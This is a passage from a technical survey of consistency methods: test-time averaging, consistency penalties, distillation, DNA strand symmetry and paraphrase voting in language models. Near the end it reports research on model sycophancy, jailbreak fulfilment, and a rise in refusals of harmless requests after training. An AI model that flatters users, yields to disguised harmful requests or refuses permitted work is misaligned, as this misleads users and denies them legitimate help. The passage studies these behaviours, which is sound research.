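Chen and colleagues describe this as saving 79% of forward passes, but that figure counts only the seven extra views. The saving is 69% when the first view is included. With a threshold of 5%, averaging 46% of the patches kept the full gain.

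Dividing the extra passes by the gain shows what each additional correct answer costs, if we treat balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy:

| Method, tissue networks on TCGA-UT | Passes per patch | Gain (points) | Extra passes per additional correct patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight views, 21% of patches | 2.5 | 0.43 | 340 |
| Eight views, 46% of patches | 4.2 | 0.50 | 640 |
| Four flipped views, all patches | 4 | 0.38 | 800 |
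| Eight views, all patches | 8 | 0.50 | 1,400 |

Selecting which patches to average works better than cutting the number of views for every patch. It also makes averaging more competitive with the penalty. At 2.5 passes per patch, the penalty in the earlier example breaks even with averaging after about 610,000 queries, instead of 129,000.

When there are many classes, entropy can miss patches near a boundary. The 25% threshold corresponds to an entropy of 0.86 on this dataset. A patch that the network splits evenly between two classes has an entropy of only 0.69, so the rule would not select it even though it lies exactly on the boundary. The gap between the two highest probabilities would identify such patches, but Chen and colleagues did not test it as a selection rule.

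This kind of rule is unlikely to make averaging more accurate, because entropy hardly distinguishes helpful changes from harmful ones. The program saves computation on stable patches but still makes both kinds of change.

Selective averaging also loses exact invariance, because the decision to average depends on which view the user supplies. Suppose that view gives a class a probability of 0.96 and each of the other seven views gives it 0.3. The program accepts the first prediction, although the full average is 0.38. If the user supplies the same patch in another orientation, the program averages all eight views and rejects the class.

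With two classes and two DNA strands, the risk is much smaller. Suppose the program skips averaging when the model gives one class a probability of at least 0.95 on the supplied strand. If the model gives "promoter" 0.96 on that strand and neither class reaches 0.95 on the other, "promoter" must get more than 0.05 on the other strand. The two "promoter" probabilities then add up to more than 1, so the average also favours "promoter". The predicted class can differ from the full average only when the model gives opposite classes at least 0.95 on the two strands.

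### Teaching one run to match the average

Distillation trains a network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a teacher that takes more computation to run. If the teacher is a test-time average, the student can learn to give nearly the same answer in one run. Radosavovic and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as data distillation. They ran a trained model on scaled and mirrored copies of unlabelled images, combined its predictions into new labels, and retrained on them.

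With class probabilities, the student s minimises its cross-entropy against the averaged prediction f̄:

distillation loss = −Σ f̄ᵢ(x) ln sᵢ(x)

For the promoter pair, f̄ is (0.65, 0.35) on both strands. If the student starts as a copy of the original network, its gradients on the promoter logits are 0.25 on the first strand and −0.25 on the second, so training moves both predictions towards 0.65. Training the student requires no labels, like training with a consistency penalty. Because the targets differ between inputs, the student cannot reach a low loss by giving every input the same answer, whereas a network trained on a penalty alone can.

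Distillation takes a similar amount of compute to the penalty. For 100,000 inputs and 3 epochs, training the student takes 900,000 passes if it sees one view of each input per epoch. The teacher's predictions can be stored and reused, so they add only 200,000 passes for two views or 800,000 for eight. Distillation uses less compute overall than test-time averaging after 1.1 million queries with two views, or about 243,000 with eight. It has no λ to tune, and the teacher can be a closed model if its owner permits this. The student's agreement is only approximate, so its predictions can still flip near a decision boundary.

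Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, measured the saving for a language model that classifies text. Their teacher takes a weighted average of the predictions from several differently worded prompts. The student uses the same 7-billion-parameter model with a small set of additional trained weights:

| Texts | Averaging over prompts | Student | Speed-up |
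| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube comments | 386 s | 35 s | 11× |
| Film reviews | 577 s | 42 s | 14× |
| Amazon reviews | 4,336 s | 252 s | 17× |
| Yahoo questions | 9,852 s | 268 s | 36× |

They report that the students predicted about as well as their teachers, and that learning from this teacher took only two to four epochs.

An ordinary student learns only the average prediction, so its output cannot indicate when the views disagree. Nemani and colleagues train a student to predict a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. The student outputs one positive number per class. Outputs of (6.5, 3.5) and (65, 35) both give the first class a mean probability of 0.65, but the standard deviation is 0.14 for the first output and 0.05 for the second. The student trains on the separate predictions for each prompt, so it can learn how much they usually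 vary.

In some cases the student does better than its teacher. Jelea, Belbachir and Leordeanu (2025), in *Learning from Random Subspace Exploration*, counted salmon in murky underwater video. Their teacher averages predictions over copies of each frame with random noise added along the main directions in which the images vary. The mean counting error was 1.5 fish without averaging, 1.3 with it and 1.2 for the student in a single run. During training, the student gave less weight to pixels where the teacher's predictions disagreed.

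This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test set had only 30 frames, and the student also trained on additional unlabelled frames. No second student was trained on the original network's single-run predictions for the same frames, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from averaging rather than from the extra data. Adding noise is also not a symmetry transformation, so we can infer little from this result about consistency between orientations.

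Distillation can also teach a student to reproduce a bad average. In Jelea and colleagues' test on small photographs, averaging over rotated copies increased the number of errors by 13%, and averaging over crops increased it by 34%. A student distilled from those averages would learn the extra errors, and the user could no longer avoid them by turning averaging off.

Video networks often average their predictions over several clips and crops from each recording. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) reports that using fewer clips and crops reduced accuracy much less for a network trained on a teacher's predictions than for the same network trained on labels. Distillation can therefore reduce the amount of averaging needed.

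*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation for a model that reads a million letters of DNA at once. Several teachers were first trained on shifted and reverse-complemented sequences. A single student then learned to reproduce their predictions on sequences with the same changes and with added mutations. The student matched or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting a mutation's effect, though those comparisons do not isolate the effect of distillation. Predicting the effect of one mutation takes two runs, one with the mutation and one without. Averaging over both strands would take four runs, or twenty with five teachers.

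## When forcing agreement lowers accuracy

Agreement between views usually helps, but forcing it can make predictions worse. The correct label may change with the transformation, the consistency penalty may be too strong, the network may never have learned to handle transformed inputs, or the transformation may preserve the label for only some inputs. These problems need different remedies, and some affect test-time averaging much more than the training penalty.

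### When the label depends on the transformation

Suppose the true probability of a class is a for one view and b for the other. If a flexible network predicts u and v, squared error with a squared penalty gives

objective = ½(u − a)² + ½(v − b)² + λ(u − v)²

Both derivatives are zero at the minimum:

u − a + 2λ(u − v) = 0

v − b − 2λ(u − v) = 0

Adding the equations gives u + v = a + b, so the mean of the two predictions stays correct. Subtracting them gives

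u − v = (a − b) / (1 + 4λ)

The penalty therefore shrinks a real difference between the views but never quite removes it. Averaging does remove it. An accurate network predicts a and b, and averaging replaces both with (a + b)/2, which is also the limit of the penalised predictions as λ grows. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.1:

| Method | First view | Second view | Mean squared distance from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
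| No penalty | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.013 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.071 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.145 |
| Averaging | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.160 |

At λ = 0.5 the predictions are much closer to 0.5, but both are still on the right side of it. Averaging leaves the network no basis for classifying either view. The penalty does more harm when the true values are not balanced around 0.5. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the predictions at λ = 0.5 are 0.7 and 0.5, and any larger λ puts the second view in the wrong class.

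### Telling the strands apart

In Ma's strand test, the network has to tell which strand a gene is on, so a perfect network would flip on every sequence. The sequences are 1,024 letters long, each centred on the point where copying of the gene starts. Ma fine-tuned three networks on about 63,000 sequences, with λ at 0.5 and with no penalty:

| Network | MCC, no penalty | MCC, λ = 0.5 | Flip rate, no penalty | Flip rate, λ = 0.5 |
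| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NT-v2 | 0.635 | 0.606 | 62.7% | 27.4% |
| HyenaDNA | 0.405 | 0.315 | 84.6% | 75.4% |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.473 | 0.390 | 80.9% | 49.4% |

All three networks flipped less often and became less accurate. Accuracy fell only moderately, which fits the derivation, where a finite λ changes a decision only if the network's mean prediction for the two strands already leans one way. But the derivation assumes squared error, so it can't be used to predict how much accuracy falls under cross-entropy and symmetric KL.

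Ma did not run averaging on this task because it would impose a false symmetry, but we can work out the result. The averaged prediction is the same for both strands, so it is right for exactly one of them. If both orientations are equally common, the accuracy is 50% and the MCC is zero, however good the network is.

With the penalty, NT-v2's prediction does not flip between strands on 72.6% of sequences, so it gets exactly one of the two strands wrong on each of these. If the two labels are about equally common, an MCC of 0.606 means roughly 20% errors on the sequences as supplied, so the network must be wrong on about half or more of the reverse complements. This is odd, because the reverse complement of one strand's promoter should look much like a promoter from the other strand, and a network that had learned the task would do about equally well on both. The small loss of MCC on the supplied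 sequences therefore understates the damage.

Ma's remedy is to relabel or mask the outputs that should differ between strands. A mask multiplies those outputs by zero before the program computes the penalty. If a network predicts both whether a sequence contains a promoter and which strand its gene is on, the penalty applies only to the promoter output. Test-time averaging can use the same mask, so that the strand output comes only from the supplied sequence.

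Relabelling would work better for the strand test, because taking the reverse complement swaps the two classes. If the network gives "plus strand" a probability of 0.8 on a sequence and 0.3 on its reverse complement, swapping the classes turns the 0.3 into 0.7. The predictions then nearly agree, and their average, 0.75, uses both strands. In this sense, the control shows the harm of aligning predictions wrongly as much as the harm of assuming a symmetry that is missing.

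Both fixes require knowing which outputs depend on the strand. Ma names DNA replication and epigenetic modifications as areas where the symmetry cannot be assumed. However, ten of the 18 tasks that Ma treats as fully symmetric concern histone marks, which are epigenetic modifications.

### The least error of an invariant network

An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label. If the correct labels differ, the best choice is the most common one, and the classifier gets every input with a different label wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* that the sum of these errors over all orbits is the lowest error rate any invariant classifier can reach. For squared error, the corresponding minimum is the variance of the true values within each orbit. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it is 0.16, equal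 to the error from averaging in the first table.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) analyses a case where a quarter of the data obeys the symmetry and the other orbits are split evenly between two labels. The best possible accuracy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends this kind of bound to calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

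Wang and colleagues tested the theory on digits, using a network with the eight rotations and reflections of a square built in. These are some of its accuracies and those of an ordinary network:

| Digit | Printed, ordinary | Printed, invariant | Handwritten, ordinary | Handwritten, invariant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
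| 5 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| All ten | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% |

If a printed 6 were exactly an upside-down 9, the invariant network would get at least 10% of all digits wrong. It got only 7.5% wrong, probably because the two shapes differ slightly in some fonts. Handwritten digits have a less obvious conflict, since a reflected 2 can look like a 5. The same limits apply to averaging an ordinary network's predictions over all eight orientations. A network trained with a finite penalty can do better than these limits because it need not be exactly invariant.

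### When the penalty is too strong

If the two views have the same true value, the shrinkage formula gives a difference of zero for every λ. By Ma's theorem for symmetric labels, the penalty then does no harm at the optimum, but a large λ can still prevent training from reaching it.

The squared-error example shows one way this can happen. If gradient descent adjusts u and v directly with learning rate η, each step multiplies the error of the mean prediction by 1 − η and the difference between the predictions by 1 − η(1 + 4λ). Training is stable only if η is below 2/(1 + 4λ). At λ = 5 this limit is 0.095, so each step removes less than 10% of the error in the mean. The two predictions agree long before they are accurate, and if training stops early they will agree on a poor answer. In a real network the predictions share weights, which can worsen the conflict between agreement and accuracy,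 because the quickest way to make them agree may be to ignore useful parts of the input.

Ma varied λ on two tasks with NT-v2. On H3K27ac, a histone mark, λ = 0.1 was best. It raised the MCC from 0.441 to 0.475 and the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.784 to 0.812, and slightly improved calibration. Larger values made the predictions more consistent but gradually less accurate. By λ = 0.7 the flip rate had fallen from 32.2% to 19.4%, and the correlation between strands had risen from 0.70 to 0.88.

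That flip rate is still higher than the 15.3% in Ma's main results for ordinary augmentation on the same task. Giving both strands the same label may therefore improve consistency more than a strong penalty does, though these figures come from separate single runs.

The second task was to predict a CAGE profile, which records where copying of DNA into RNA begins. λ = 0.5 gave both the lowest error and the highest correlation between strands (0.956). Ma advises starting with λ between 0.1 and 0.3 and raising it as long as accuracy and consistency both improve. The sweeps kept the learning rate and training length fixed, so some of the drop in accuracy at high λ on H3K27ac may have occurred because those settings suited a weaker penalty.

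A much stronger penalty worked well on photographs. In Botev and colleagues' sweeps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, λ = 1 was close to the best value for both datasets, and accuracy fell only at very large values. After allowing for the different definitions and temperatures, their λ of 1 is about 20 times as strong as Ma's 0.1 on inputs where the model is undecided, so a value that works in one paper is a poor guide for another task.

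### When the network never learned the transformed inputs

Averaging can fail badly even if people would give every view the same label. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four kinds of classifier on three sets of medical images, each only 28 × 28 pixels. At test time, the program averaged predictions over 50 altered copies of each image. It flipped, cropped and blurred the images, rotated them by up to 15 degrees, and changed their brightness and contrast. Averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, including four of these five:

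| Images | Classifier | Single run | Averaged over 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorectal tissue | Small convolutional network | 88.1% | 59.6% |
| Colorectal tissue | ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 55.4% |
| Blood cells | ResNet-18 | 95.7% | 85.7% |
| Blood cells | Logistic regression | 74.7% | 67.1% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-18 | 74.2% | 75.8% |

The largest loss in accuracy was 31.6 points. The classifiers had apparently been trained only on unaltered images, and the average left out the prediction for the original image. With a single altered copy, ResNet-18 lost as much as 43 points on colorectal tissue, so the altered images caused the loss and averaging over 50 copies recovered part of it. According to the paper's abstract, adding more copies makes the harm worse, but in its results for the convolutional networks, accuracy drops sharply with one copy and then partly recovers as more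 are added.

Including the original image helped when there were few altered copies. The small network lost 8.6 points on tissue with the original and one altered copy, compared with 37.0 with the altered copy alone. The benefit faded with ten or more copies because the original had a weight of at most one eleventh.

Medeiros blames batch normalisation, whose stored statistics come from the training images. Recomputing those statistics on altered images cut ResNet-18's accuracy loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3 with ten copies and the original, but it made the results on tissue worse. Batch normalisation also can't explain why the two simplest classifiers, which don't use it, lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. An error in preparing the altered images could produce a similar pattern. Passing the images through the same program with every alteration set to zero could rule this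 out, but the paper reports no such test.

The tissue images are shrunken versions of the standardised colorectal dataset that Chen and colleagues used, on which averaging raised mean accuracy by less than a percentage point. Chen and colleagues also trained their classifiers on one view of each patch, so a lack of augmentation at that stage does not explain the difference by itself. But their networks were pretrained on large image collections, usually with augmentation. Their averages also always included the original image, and the other views were only quarter turns and reflections, which rearrange pixels without changing their values. Rotating an image by 15 degrees requires computing new pixel values, which alters much of an image 28 pixels wide.

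Tissue patches already appear in every orientation, so flipping them should produce familiar images even for a network trained without augmentation. The crops, small rotations and blur are more likely to have caused the harm. Medeiros tested flips only together with rotations and crops, and found that this group did more harm than changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness. The resulting advice to prefer those changes therefore does not apply to exact symmetries such as flips.

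### Data that favour one orientation

In theory, averaging can also lower accuracy when the labels are truly invariant. Suppose the correct output is x₁, and a reflection leaves x₁ unchanged but flips the sign of a second feature, x₂. If the two features are nearly equal in the training data, the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ fits almost as well as x₁ alone. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, this model correctly predicts 1, but it predicts 5 for the reflected input, so the average is 3.

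*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear regression with more examples than features, such correlations can make the averaged model's error grow without limit. Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem does not cover this case because it requires the transformations to leave the input distribution unchanged.

In the same setting, augmentation always helps, because it shows the model both signs of x₂. A consistency penalty would also help in the example, since the difference between 1 and 5 comes entirely from the weight on x₂. Unfamiliar views are mainly a problem for averaging, because the penalty includes them in training. However, Lawrence and colleagues show that with more features than examples, augmentation can increase the error even when the data are symmetric.

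Forcing agreement can also take away orientation as a useful clue. Wang and colleagues trained a robot to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Different shades of grey marked the two sides of the workspace, so the mirror image of a real scene never occurred and no labels conflicted. A network with mirror symmetry built in succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. The symmetric network had to learn which shades belonged to which side, while the ordinary one could use position directly. A strong enough consistency penalty would probably create the same difficulty.

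Enforcing symmetry does not always reduce accuracy when data have a preferred orientation. Lawrence and colleagues found strong orientation preferences in standard datasets of molecules and three-dimensional shapes, but symmetric methods still improved predictions on some of them.

### When the transformation is safe for only some classes

A transformation that suits most classes can harm a few without lowering average accuracy. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random crops that kept as little as 8% of the photograph. Average accuracy rose as the crops became more severe, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. These figures are averages over 20 networks, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

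They argue that a crop may preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. However, weight decay, which only discourages large weights, also harmed individual classes. In a statistical test, they found evidence against any improvement for 4.5% of classes with crops and 30.3% with weight decay. Unequal effects across classes therefore do not prove that a transformation has changed the labels.

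Later work reduced the estimated harm from crops. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored the predictions with annotations that accept any correct label, because many ImageNet photographs fit more than one. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. For "barn spider", the strongest crops now gave the best accuracy.

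Some of the harm was real. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so training on it as "car" teaches the network to call wheels cars. Cropping images of cars therefore lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class. This explains why Balestriero and colleagues could not solve the problem by removing augmentation from the classes it harmed. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for classes with more false positives, which raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

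*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method to narrow the range of accuracies across classes. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026), ordinary augmentation widened the accuracy gap between common and rare animal breeds by 15.7%, from 12.8 to about 14.8 points, and the gap grew with all three random seeds.

All these experiments concern augmentation, but a consistency penalty relies on the same assumption about labels. It would train the network to give the same prediction for the whole car and for the crop of its wheel. Test-time averaging would mix the two predictions, as in the earlier example where averaging changed "palace" to "dome".

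### Excessive invariance

Forcing agreement can also make a network give the same answer to inputs whose correct answers differ. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) argued that networks are vulnerable to attack partly because they are insensitive to changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then showed that training for robustness can increase this insensitivity. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust network still classifies it as a 3.

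Researchers examined a network that was certified, for 87% of test digits, to keep the same answer when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit so that people might read them differently. The network agreed with the human labels on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed the same answer for images whose correct label had changed.

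A smaller limit would avoid these errors but leave the network sensitive to larger changes that don't affect the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that always separates the two kinds of change is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They used handwritten digits because networks for harder images were not yet robust enough to show the problem. Exact symmetries, such as the one between the two DNA strands, avoid this trade-off when the label is symmetric too, because all transformed versions of an input then have the same label. Penalties on noise, crops and rewordings don't have this guarantee, since those changes can alter the correct label.

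*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests whether models that match images to captions give stable scores when a caption's wording changes and lower scores when its meaning changes. CLIP-family models did well on both tests, while SigLIP models did worse on both and preferred the correct caption to an altered one only about half the time. Sensitivity to meaning and stability under rewording can therefore improve together. When data come from different environments, keeping information that varies between them can also lower the error if it helps to predict the label (*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, 2026).

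### Checks before deployment

Each problem leaves different evidence, and most of the checks need only labelled validation data:

| Possible problem | Check | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label depends on the transformation | Try to predict the label from the orientation alone | Better accuracy than guessing |
| The penalty is too strong | Train with several values of λ, including zero | Validation loss rises while disagreement falls |
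| The network never learned the transformed inputs | Measure accuracy on each transformation separately | Some views do much worse than the original |
| The transformation is safe for only some classes | Count corrections, corruptions and false predictions by class | Corruptions or false predictions concentrate in a few classes |

Lawrence and colleagues' test for the first row compares how well orientation predicts the label before and after randomly transforming the inputs. They also train a classifier to tell original inputs from randomly transformed ones. If every orientation is equally common, the classifier can't exceed 50% accuracy. If only one orientation occurs, the best possible accuracy is 75% for two DNA strands and about 94% for eight views of an image, because some random transformations leave the input unchanged. A high score shows that some orientations are more common than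 others, but not that this affects the labels.

A network may have low accuracy on a transformed view because it has not learned to handle such inputs or because the transformation has changed their correct labels. Asking people to label a sample of the transformed inputs can show which explanation is right, as can training on transformed copies with the original labels. If accuracy on those copies recovers and accuracy on the originals holds, the problem was unfamiliarity, but if classes such as 6 and 9 remain confused even on the training set, the labels conflict. Measuring accuracy on single views would have revealed the failure in Medeiros's experiments before any averaging.

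If a problem appears only after deployment, the user can switch averaging off. A user who stores the prediction for each view can also compare single-view and averaged accuracy once the correct labels arrive. Undoing a consistency penalty without retraining requires a copy of the network saved before the penalised training.

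## Rephrased prompts and language models

Nobody can list every wording of a question, and paraphrases do not form a group, because a rephraser that turns one wording into another will rarely turn the second back into the first. Averaging over paraphrases therefore does not guarantee exact invariance, and two users who start from different wordings can still get different answers.

Language models usually answer in words, so researchers tend to take a majority vote instead of a mean. How much voting improves consistency depends on how often the model gives its most common answer. If a model answers A on 60% of wordings and B on the rest, two users with one random wording each get different answers 48% of the time. If each user takes a vote over five random wordings, this only falls to 43%. If the model answers A on 90% of wordings, the same vote lowers the figure from 18% to 2%. Voting would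 probably help somewhat less with real paraphrases, because a rephraser tends to stay close to the wording it starts from.

Averaging over paraphrases at test time requires a person or another model to write them, which takes time and may change the question. Training on paraphrases has a related problem, because it covers only a sample of wordings and users will write others.

### Training on the majority answer

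Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, present a training method that needs several wordings of each question but no correct labels. The wordings come from templates, which are fixed forms of words into which a program inserts each question. For every question, training goes through these steps:

1. The program puts the question into each template and computes the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. The likeliest answer is that template's vote.
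2. If more than half of the templates vote for the same answer, it becomes the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct label. Otherwise training skips the question.
3. A cross-entropy loss raises the probability of the pseudo-label under every template.
4. Among the templates that voted with the majority, the program picks the few with the largest lead over the next answer and averages their predictions. A KL loss pulls all the other templates towards this average, more strongly when they give the pseudo-label a much lower probability. A Jensen–Shannon penalty also pulls the chosen templates together.

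If all the templates already agree with high confidence, there is nothing to split, and the Jensen–Shannon penalty covers all of them.

Suppose five templates give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3. A wins by four votes to one. If the program picks the two confident templates at 0.9 and 0.8, the target is their mean, 0.85, and the other three move towards it, including two that already favour A. Swarm distillation, an earlier method that compares the templates in pairs, would pull all five towards their overall mean of 0.65.

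Hejabi and colleagues call the fourth step representation alignment, although its losses compare output probabilities. After training, the model's internal representations just before the answer were also more similar across templates on 10 of the 11 datasets.

The datasets cover four kinds of classification task, with 4 to 15 templates each. The table gives average changes for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Agreement is the probability that the model gives the same answer with two randomly chosen templates. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its spread is the standard deviation across templates.

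| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Spread of F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All steps | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |
| Pseudo-labels only (steps 1–3) | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the pseudo-labels. Comparing the templates' predictions adds about 0.6 points of F1 and does not improve agreement. This fits the earlier data augmentation result that training every view on the same label already penalises disagreement. Here, the label comes from a vote. The gains were uneven across datasets. The score on HellaSwag rose from 35.4 to 70.3, which accounts for over a third of the average gain in F1. A small Llama model improved by similar amounts.

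Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on unseen wordings using ANLI, three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. They trained on 5 or 10 of the 15 templates and tested on the last 5. Scores and agreement mostly rose with the number of training templates. On one dataset, results dipped slightly with 10 templates and improved with all 15, but that training included the test templates. The method also carried over between tasks. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairings, by 7.6 points on average, though they did not train on the three datasets where the vote was least reliable.

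### When the majority is wrong

If training succeeds completely, every wording of a question gets the answer that won the vote. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and that 80% of wordings get the right answer on some questions and 20% do on the others. If the first kind makes up 70% of the questions, training raises average accuracy from 62% to 70%. If it makes up 40%, training lowers average accuracy from 44% to 40%. Agreement between wordings reaches 100% in both cases, so someone without labels could not tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

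The three datasets with unreliable votes show a mild form of this. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Before training, the Qwen model's answers already agreed across templates 85.0% of the time, with an F1 of only 11.5. Training raised agreement to 87.0% and lowered F1 to 10.0. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, agreement rose by 0.9 points and F1 fell by 0.7. On CB, a small dataset similar to ANLI, agreement rose by 3.5 points and F1 hardly changed. The losses may be small because the model was already mostly consistent on WiC and WSC, which left few right answers for training to overturn.

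### A medical model trained on paraphrase pairs

With correct labels, training doesn't have to trust the vote. Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned the medical model MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of wordings of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. To prevent the collapse to constant "Yes" answers that the consistency loss alone had caused, they added the task loss on both wordings:

training loss = ½ · symmetric KL + ℓ(original wording) + ℓ(paraphrase)

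Relative to the mean task loss of the two wordings, the weight of the symmetric KL is λ = 0.25. The training images came from the MIMIC-CXR collection, and PadChest is a Spanish collection that the model did not train on:

| Test questions | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR (158) | 14.6% | 4.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| PadChest (250) | 13.6% | 7.8% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

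The drop in flips on MIMIC-CXR is too large to be due to chance. The drop in accuracy is only three answers, which could easily be due to chance, but a test of 158 questions could also miss a real loss of a few points. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report a model trained on the same pairs with the labels alone, so we cannot tell how many of the flips disappeared because of the consistency term and how many because the model was trained on both wordings.

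Sadanandan and Behzadan trained only a small set of added weights in layers 15 to 19. They chose these layers because a component of the representation at layer 17 changed depending on whether a question asked about the presence of a finding or about ruling it out. In one example, undoing the change in this component reversed 28% of the shift in the log-odds, compared with 8% for randomly chosen components. But on validation questions, training layers 0 to 10 worked best, reducing the average shift between wordings by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19 and 63% for layers 25 to 33. Sadanandan and Behzadan suspect that early layers work better because training them can stop the sensitivity from arising.

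### Using the answer to a clean prompt as the target

Paraphrases of a prompt deserve equal trust, but sometimes one version of a prompt deserves more trust than another. Language models tend to agree with opinions that users express, even wrong ones, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. For example, a user might add "I like answer A" to an exam question. The remark gives no evidence that A is correct, so the model should give the same answer as it would without the remark.

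Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first let the model answer the clean prompt. They then train it to produce the same answer when the prompt includes the cue. The target is one-sided, since only the prediction for the altered prompt moves. These are some results for Google models, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as the measure of capability:

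| Model | Wrong suggestion resisted, before | After | MMLU before | MMLU after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

Capability hardly changed, partly because the targets came from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues used stored answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, as targets instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

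The side effects were larger for jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past the model's training. Here the model is trained to give the disguised request the same refusal it gives the plain one. On average over two tests, the share of disguised requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled fell from 57.5% to 5.7%. But the share of harmless requests it answered, in a set chosen to look harmful, also fell, from 93.8% to 75.5%. A variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words had smaller effects on both measures. The model fulfilled 38.1% of the disguised requests and answered 88.3% of the harmless ones. Those harmless requests are unusual by design, so ordinary users would notice less of a change.

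This training assumes that the clean answer is good. Otherwise it would spread bad behaviour, just as a wrong majority spreads a wrong answer. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the requests that the model refused when they were undisguised. In 2026, Africa and Mani reported a case of bad behaviour spreading in models that were already sycophantic. Consistency training made these models more sycophantic, according to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026).

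Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the trained models can still use correct cues. On two small models, they compared four methods: the two from Irpan and colleagues, and two from 2026, one matching attention patterns and the other matching the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer. All four reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions that the models got wrong unaided, the drop in following a correct cue differed from the drop for a wrong one by −2 to +7 percentage points. The training losses make this result likely, since a model that ignores every cue minimises all of them.

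The effect of training also depended on the cue's position. Every training cue came before the question. With cues of similar initial strength, the method that matches activations removed 82% of cue following in Llama-3.1-8B when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. Placing training cues at several positions made the word-matching method work on cues at the end of the prompt too, though on Llama it halved the effect on cues at the start.

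As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own answers to prompts without cues. On Gemma-2-2B, this alone produced two thirds of the word-matching method's reduction in following the trained cue. On Llama, it made the model follow cues more often.

### Training and unseen tasks

A model that responds consistently to rephrased prompts on its training tasks may not do so on new ones. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*) trained four models on 48 datasets, using several templates for each dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets from task types not used in training. They compared ordinary training on many templates with the same training plus a Jensen–Shannon penalty on differences between a model's predictions for different wordings.

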